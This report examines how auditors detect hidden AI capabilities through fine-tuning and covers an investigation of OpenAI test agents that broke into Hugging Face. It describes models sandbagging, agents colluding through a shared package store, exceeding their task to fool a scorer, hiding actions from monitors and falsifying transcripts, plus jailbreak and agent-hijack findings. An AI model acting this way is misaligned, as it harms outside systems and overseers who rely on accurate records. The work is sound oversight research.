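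Fine-tuning can often show whether a model with a low score lacks the knowledge being tested or has it but does not show it. The auditor trains a copy of the model on a few correctly answered questions, then tests it on others. If one worked example raises the score on 400 new questions from 27 to 70 per cent, the example can't have supplied all those answers, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge. If the score stays at 27 per cent, the auditor learns much less, because the model may lack the knowledge or the training may have failed to bring it out.

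*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. If the task is translating French words, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. Enough training examples can also teach a model something it never knew.

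A model can underperform without any intention to deceive. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They also compare a developer who hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions.

### Models locked with a password

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones. They trained open models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the results with how well the models did when given it.

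For programming and mathematics, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a broad multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. On a fourth task, explaining faults in code, training on reference explanations left the model well short of its performance with the password, but training on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close.

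The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When trained on examples written by a weaker model, the locked model usually did better than that model but stayed well below its own full ability, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers and needs no examples. It recovered most of the ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

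Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game*. They found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Steering, which adds a fixed amount to a model's activations, failed.

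Le and colleagues found that steering had failed partly because it did not move the activations to the right values. In one small model, a measurement taken from the activations was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Performance stayed low until the measurement had moved about three fifths of the way from −28 to 68, then rose sharply. Setting it to zero recovered only 26 per cent of the lost performance, while setting it to 68 recovered nearly all. Across eleven locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this kind of edit recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99, 94 and 44 per cent.

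These results make the method look better than it would in an audit, because Le and colleagues found the unlocked value by giving the model its password. An auditor without the password would need another way to observe the model doing its best. An edit that worked on one kind of underperformance also did not transfer to others, such as underperformance caused by an instruction in the prompt. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone who can edit activations this way usually has the weights and could fine-tune the model instead. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still treated fine-tuning on a few correct examples as a strong baseline for new methods.

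### Knowledge that training was supposed to remove

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the knowledge was really gone. They took 65 versions of the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced by eight unlearning methods, and tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from each. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, while six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or disturbing its activations.

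| Unlearning method | Correct answers after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that Representation Rerouting had removed the knowledge. The last method in the table resisted tampering much better, but it left a model that could barely hold a conversation. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The examples were extracts from biology papers, so the training may have taught the models a few answers, but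 one update could hardly have taught them enough to explain such a large gain.

Che and colleagues also asked whether auditors can use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own attack, which most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

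An auditor who used fine-tuning to estimate the worst case would therefore have been too optimistic about five models. The 65 models are also closely related, mostly snapshots taken at eight points during each method's training, so the success rate could be different for another family. Tampering was less useful for predicting exactly how vulnerable each model was. With four predictors, adding tampering results to the prompt attack results raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

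### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

In both sets of experiments, the researchers knew that an ability had been there, but the auditors in the UK institute's sandbagging game did not. They had to pick out two underperforming models from five, and Taylor and colleagues later worked out which methods had helped them. One of the two models, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges.

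| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Repeated mistakes with its tools, though an honest model made similar ones | Frequent, especially for models with odd habits |
| Trying different prompts | Smaller gains than an honest model | A gain of 8 points on hacking | Honest models improved as much or more, even with irrelevant prompts |
| Probes for deception | High scores on many tests | No useful signal | Set off by double negatives and repeated answer options |
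| Training on one correct example of the same task | Full recovery | Full recovery, but only after the game | A gain of 10 points for an honest model on science questions |

Before they could train the models, the auditors advised that only Cedar was fit for release. They were 95 per cent sure that a model called Yew was underperforming. Yew was a small model performing at its full ability, but the other team had padded it with layers that did nothing, so it looked large and the auditors expected more from it.

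Training changed the auditors' minds about Cedar, which improved sharply after one example, and they also cleared a model they had wrongly suspected. But they dropped their correct suspicion of Oak because they had run out of time to train it on hacking challenges, and training on other tasks had not improved its hacking. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a single hacking example after the game, its score rose by 35 points. The auditors' final result of two out of five therefore understates what fine-tuning could have found, although the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities when they ran the extra tests.

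Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any hidden capabilities from either of the two models that were underperforming. Adding random noise to the weights improved scores by an average of 9 per cent on tasks where a model was underperforming and 4 per cent where it was not. This difference is too small to conclude that a model is underperforming.

The auditors' method of measuring gains may have added to the false alarms. They saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that improved most on the test. If a model's true score on 100 questions were 50 per cent, the best of ten independent results would average nearly 8 points too high. Versions from one training run are not independent, so the real effect was probably smaller, but it could explain part of an honest model's 10-point gain.

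Taylor and colleagues conclude that it is easier to remove underperformance than to prove it. They advise developers to train models on examples of the test task before measuring a dangerous ability, whether or not anyone suspects the model of underperforming. The auditor can then estimate the model's abilities without having to decide whether it was hiding any.

### When training recovers nothing

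Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several reasons why fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability the model has. The human examples used for training may be worse than what the model can do its own way. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts could make them worse. A model might also recognise that it did not write the examples, imitate them during training, and go back to underperforming when it writes for itself.

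The examples may also leave out the task that matters. Suppose an auditor has ten dangerous tasks and trains the model on five chosen at random. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that it will not be trained on that task. Oak's behaviour shows that this is a practical concern.

Models that reason at length before answering cause further difficulties. In *An empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on examples that paired its own reasoning with another model's answers. This consistently made it worse at mathematics, because the answers often ignored the plan in the reasoning. The damage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the examples where the two conflicted. An auditor who didn't notice the conflict could mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

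Some other training methods in the study recovered hidden performance by making the model worse at following its standing instructions in general, including the instruction to underperform. The same training might not recover performance in a model that underperforms without being told to.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning could fail to recover an ability a model was known to have, but training on correct examples recovered it quickly.

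### When training teaches something new

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it was. Oak's hacking score rose 35 points after training on one example but only 13 points when it was given its password, so the training seems to have done more than remove the lock. In the same study, most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one example game. Their opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win every time by repeating the example.

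Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model has learned from its training examples. They start with its surprise at each correct answer, measured in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in four has a surprise of 2 bits, and a model that is certain of it has none. The information the model has absorbed from n examples is

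(total surprise at the n answers, each measured before training on it) − n × (average surprise at new answers after training).

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, at 2 bits of surprise per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits after ten examples. The first drops to 0.2 after one example, as if it had only needed to find out what the auditor wanted. Its total surprise is 2 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.8 bits. Ten answers at the final rate would total 2 bits, so it has absorbed the difference, 1.8 bits. The second improves by equal steps of 0.18 bits, for a total of 11.9 bits, so it has absorbed 9.9. The two models had the same scores before and after training, but the second had much more to learn.

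Teaching should also take more examples when a task has many separate parts. If the task requires 20 facts and each example contains one at random, a model that knows none of them will need about 72 examples on average to see them all. These are simplified cases, and the measure depends on how the auditor trains the model. A model that is only learning the required answer format also improves quickly at first, which can look like it is recovering a hidden ability.

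Auditors can also limit how much of the model fine-tuning can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, about as much as a couple of sentences. They could hold a simple habit, such as always picking the longest answer, but not a textbook's worth of biology. An auditor who gets a large gain from so few parameters has good evidence that the knowledge was already in the model.

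### Objections to retraining

The retrained copy's score is best read as a cautious estimate of what the model could do if someone misused it, even if the released version never gives dangerous answers. Somebody may steal the weights, use a fine-tuning service or discover a new prompt attack, and Che and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning gives a rough warning of what new prompt attacks could achieve. A developer can still fairly object that the retrained copy is not the product. Its score is poor evidence of how the released model will behave with ordinary users, and it doesn't prove that the developer or the model hid anything.

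The need for correct examples is harder to avoid. Few people can write a good solution to a dangerous task, and the solution may itself be dangerous. Open-ended work such as research may have no agreed right answer. When people can at least judge the results, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, but it is less reliable.

The computation needed is a weaker objection to fine-tuning, at least for small models. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks. Staff time was a bigger constraint in the sandbagging game, where 80 person-hours were not enough to train every model on every task.

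Security concerns are more serious. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and query its safety filters may learn how to defeat them. Someone could leak that knowledge, and a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

Fine-tuning through the developer's interface addresses some of these objections. The auditor uploads examples and chooses the settings, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own computers, and the auditor questions that copy through the same interface. The weights stay with the developer, which can delete the copy afterwards, and the auditor doesn't need her own hardware. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest further protections, including accounts that expire and logs of everything the auditor does.

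Companies already sell such interfaces. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model whose weights were never public. The experiment shows that the method works without access to the weights, and why a company might screen the examples that customers upload. An auditor would need an exemption from that screening, because it could block the examples she needs. She would also have to show the company her test material and trust it to train the right model. An enclave could help with both problems, though the enclaves described earlier ran models and did not train them.

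### Adding a training step to a fixed test

A regulator that relies on fixed benchmarks could still require fine-tuning before the test. The parties would agree in advance on the number of examples, the training settings and when to stop, so neither could later pick the most convenient version. For each task, the auditor would draw the examples at random from her secret questions and keep the rest for the test. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of fine-tuning attacks and standard ways to score them, could be a starting point.

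The auditor would report the scores before and after training, and apply the limit for dangerous abilities to the higher score. She could also train a trusted model of similar size in the same way. If the audited model rose from 27 to 62 per cent and the trusted one only from 26 to 31, new learning would be unlikely to explain most of the audited model's gain. The comparison is imperfect, because some models learn faster than others.

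This step would make it much harder for a model to pass a fixed test by underperforming, but only on the tasks it covers. The auditor should also be free to try more or different examples when a score does not change. In the password experiments, a limit of 16 examples would have been more than enough for programming but far too low for the multiple-choice test.

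## Case report: an investigation limited to seven questions

In the experiments described so far, somebody knew which fault the auditors were meant to find. Investigators of a real incident can't check their findings against a known answer, and they may have to accept terms set by the company involved. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, accepted such terms in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

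### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, without its usual safeguards against hacking, in environments that were supposed to keep them apart and off the internet. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and on 8 July some of them began leaving each other messages in it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

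OpenAI had unknowingly given many of these agents tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have passed by submitting the correct flag. However, they had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had found its flag without solving the task as intended. They set out to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

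According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of seven questions. Six closely match questions about what to investigate after an AI system misbehaves, from a list METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

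Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of the message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They could request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work.

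| Question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw. On the message board, they also received assignments from each other. |
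| What did they do, and in what order? | A dated account, detailed from 8 July and sparse before then. |
| What was their reasoning, and how did it change? | They first wanted help with their own tasks, then a general way to fool the scorer. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but very few held back. |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, but rarely from people. Some falsified parts of their own transcripts. |
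| Did they work together? | Yes, on large projects with coordinators and a division of labour. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and some had large enough budgets to keep trying for days. |

The agreement fixed the scope of the investigation, but the investigators could decide what to search for on each question and change the search after seeing the results. This made their work much more open than a benchmark, even though OpenAI had a say in every question.

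The answer about the agents' reasoning shows that even a restricted investigation can be useful. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In its analysis, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications, and the two motives overlap. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators' strongest argument, that the agents could already generate the flag for any task before the attack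 began and so had little need to steal answers.

Other answers are less complete. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' instructions without reproducing them, and Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the prompt. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, so the question about the models is only partly answered.

OpenAI added a reasonable question, and its own figures support the answer. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. This helps explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why hundreds of them were willing to break into another company to do it.

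### What the questions left out

That would have required asking how training produced the behaviour, which the agreement excluded. The agreement also ruled out asking whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had investigated and responded. METR's list had included the questions about training, the wider pattern and worse behaviour. OpenAI's report has since provided information on most of these subjects, but the investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

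The incident was part of a wider pattern. In May, during training, an agent left a note in the package store asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, and agents with another route were using Hugging Face credentials they had found online. The activity also continued after the period the investigators could examine. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. It adds that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

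OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing its responses. The agent broke into where the program was stored, copied it and received a reward. During part of one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems, and serious unauthorised communication between them rose sharply. These findings may matter more for preventing another incident than anything in the seven answers, and they come entirely from OpenAI's analysis of its own records.

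The same is true of its claims about safeguards. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says that running models with the instructions and software used in its products can make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both claims may be right, but monitoring that was expanded in response to an incident should be able to catch that incident. An outside tester could have tried the monitor on new attacks.

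The most revealing omission is how OpenAI's staff responded to an alert on 27 June. A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert and the response fell within the agreed period, but the seven questions were about what the agents did, not how the company responded. Wijk and colleagues' chronology goes from 26 June to an outage on 4 July without mentioning the alert. They had seen only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI had assured them that they were not missing any critical steps related to the incident in between.

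That assurance may be accurate if it refers only to the agents' route into Hugging Face, because OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July and erased the old messages. But the decision to let the run continue helps explain why the break-in was possible. It was a failure in OpenAI's own processes, and the public learned of it only because the company chose to disclose it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

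Neither report shows how far the agents would have gone, though the transcripts contain some clues. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered using a stolen email account to ask a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected. A third chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen credentials. To find out what the model would do with more at stake, investigators would have to put it in new situations and change one thing at a time. They would need access to the model to do this, because transcripts record only the situations that arose.

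### More records, same questions

The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. They began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI and received about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions.

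On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI later found the agents behind six of the 15 with a more detailed search, and estimated from a larger sample that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

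For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI found them by searching for the message board's location, so the selection no longer depended on anyone's idea of what an intrusion looks like. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. That conclusion is slightly optimistic, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95 per cent, but the set was clearly close to complete.

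The additional transcripts changed the findings considerably. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow messages from writer to reader and reconstruct projects involving hundreds of agents. They also learned that "PHASEONE" was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, not a stage of one project as they had thought.

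The seven questions stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the improvement. The extra records were probably the main reason, but the investigators also had more time and better methods, and could run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as fast.

Follow-up work probably contributed more than the new data to the discovery that agents had falsified some transcripts. An early search for deception had missed the falsified entries. The investigators found some while looking further into the results of a deception search, then designed a new search for transcript tampering. They eventually found such entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. If the rate was similar in the original 285, about 20 of those already contained them. An investigator limited to the first search would have missed them no matter how many transcripts she had.

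However, even another thousand transcripts from the same week would not have answered the excluded questions, such as what happened during training in May or why OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June.

### Relying on the records

At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign that any agent had rewritten its history on a large scale. They acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful falsification, and their search did miss some real cases.

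OpenAI reports that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs seen by its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors use a different record. The two reports were published on the same day and neither team was responsible for checking the other's, so the discrepancy remained.

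Access to logs is one of the main benefits of outside-the-box access, but auditors usually assume that a log is accurate unless a person has edited it. If the system under audit can affect what goes into the log, auditors need another record that the system cannot alter. The investigators could compare transcripts with the message board, and Hugging Face published its own account of the attack. A hardware attestation could show that nobody had changed a log since it was signed, but not that an entry was true when the system recorded it.

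The investigators also had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI that read the records for them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of which nobody could check. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, made too much of the behaviour, because other agents had approved it.

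GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, sees the investigation as a real-world test of using AI to counter rogue AI, and thinks AI came up short. The investigators reply that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That is a convincing reason to use AI, but not to rely on a model that was involved in the attack. A model from another developer could have reread a random sample of the transcripts to show how often the two models disagreed.

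### Was the investigation independent?

Critics object that three people were too few, and that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated limits the questions, chooses the dates and can edit the result. They also point out that METR and Redwood Research need the company's goodwill to be invited back. Some want investigators to have legal powers like those of plane crash investigators.

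Wijk and colleagues' own account provides some support for these objections. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report had more than 100. OpenAI also gave feedback on emphasis and tone, and they made changes in response. They say that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. But they stand by their conclusions, and say that apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing they considered important.

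They also call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI was not obliged to cooperate, but it gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back when they wrote in drafts that the data was incomplete. Their published account of the agents' motives is less convenient for OpenAI than the company's own, since it describes a long effort to deceive a scorer and not just a search for answers.

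The access was valuable, as the investigators say, but the critics are right about the scope. OpenAI had legitimate reasons to protect details of an unreleased model, but those reasons do not explain why outsiders could not ask how its staff had handled the June alert. The redactions seem to have done less damage than the choice of questions, although only people who have seen the unredacted report can be sure.

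A single case cannot show how much more a team with a wider remit would have found, since three people with six days might have answered twelve questions worse than they answered seven. It also cannot show how other developers would behave. With a less forthcoming company, outsiders might never have learned what the seven questions left out. Axios reports that in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its own investigation of the incident. The office could start asking questions without the company's consent, which METR and Redwood Research needed.

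## Records of outside audits: the access given and what it found

Some outside auditors have had more freedom than the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and others have had less. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements the company was using by late 2025. In the first, outside laboratories applied their own methods to a subject such as hacking or deception. In the second, experts in fields such as biology tried scenarios they had made up. In the third, outsiders reviewed tests that OpenAI had run. OpenAI used the third arrangement for gpt-oss, an open model that it had fine-tuned to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments, so OpenAI showed the reviewers its methods and results. It changed its procedure in response to some of their suggestions and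 gave reasons for rejecting others.

Excerpts from the contracts show that testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing and had to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely tell readers what limits they had worked under.

### Government testing before release

Government testers had some of the deepest access of 2025. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes. It also said it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early versions as well as the final launch candidates. From May 2025, the UK institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its staff had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that do not refuse harmful requests, and the written reasoning of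 the AI that monitors conversations. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

The US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The testers found two security flaws that looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A list of tests written in advance would probably not have included this attack, because the testers added the hijacking only after seeing the flaws fail on their own.

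Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its systems with and without safeguards, along with the scores its filters assigned to conversations. The testers found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works for many harmful requests. It disguised the exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. The public knows about these findings mainly from the companies' summaries, so outsiders cannot tell how many other weaknesses the testers reported or how many remain.

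### From reviewing an argument to measuring progress

METR's early audits of Anthropic checked the company's written arguments. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. METR (2026) again saw the unredacted text for a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear.

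METR's next review, in May 2026, was much more critical. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging such effects. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR had seen some of the non-public evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

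In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

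Outsiders might have noticed the faster pace from released models' scores, but they could hardly have worked out the cause. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgement. A second auditor with access to the same evidence could at least say whether they reached a similar estimate.

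| Date | Auditor and developer | Access | Choice of questions | Main finding | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US and UK institutes, OpenAI | Early versions, models without safeguards, unreleased safeguards | Testers chose their own attacks | A way to take over ChatGPT Agent; weaknesses in biological safeguards | Public accounts come mainly from OpenAI |
| 2025 | US and UK institutes, Anthropic | Systems with and without safeguards, filter scores | Testers chose their own attacks | A universal jailbreak | Public accounts come mainly from Anthropic |
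| May 2026 | METR, Anthropic | A risk report and some non-public evidence | Anthropic's claims set the subject | Conclusion not adequately supported | Much of the underlying evidence stayed private |
| Summer 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | Seven agreed questions, with free searches on each | Agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a scorer | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
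| November 2026 | METR, Anthropic | Internal data | One subject, the pace of research | Progress about twice as fast as before | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade such audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. They range from a time-limited audit, in which the auditor accepts much of what the company provides, to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. By METR's own account, its 2025 review was far from the top level. The Hugging Face investigators took less on trust, because they could check OpenAI's transcripts against the message board.

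### The case for working inside

Testing a model just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst harm could occur while a developer is using a model internally, and that the danger may depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It adds that a model may recognise a test. Apollo's own assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed under Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, illustrates the timing problem. It is dated 9 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's agents began exchanging the messages that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Nearly all of those agents ran on a different model, which OpenAI says it did not intend to release, so a test tied to a public release would not have covered it.

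Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators inside a company can examine its systems and practices more deeply, change direction more easily, and work under tighter security than they could remotely. METR's discovery of the setting that could hide agents' traffic from Anthropic's monitoring supports the first claim. They recommend starting with the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and the alignment of the models. They want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also list seven questions that any agreement has to settle, on scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation.

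In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published ten days later. OpenAI would have time to fix a problem before publication and could request redactions. Much of the assessors' work would be checking "safety claims", specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes building assessments around such claims. Auditors can then choose their own tests, but a failure that no claim covers can still go unexamined.

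### OpenAI's first agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. The protocols cover scoping, a secure workplace, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI says, in passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

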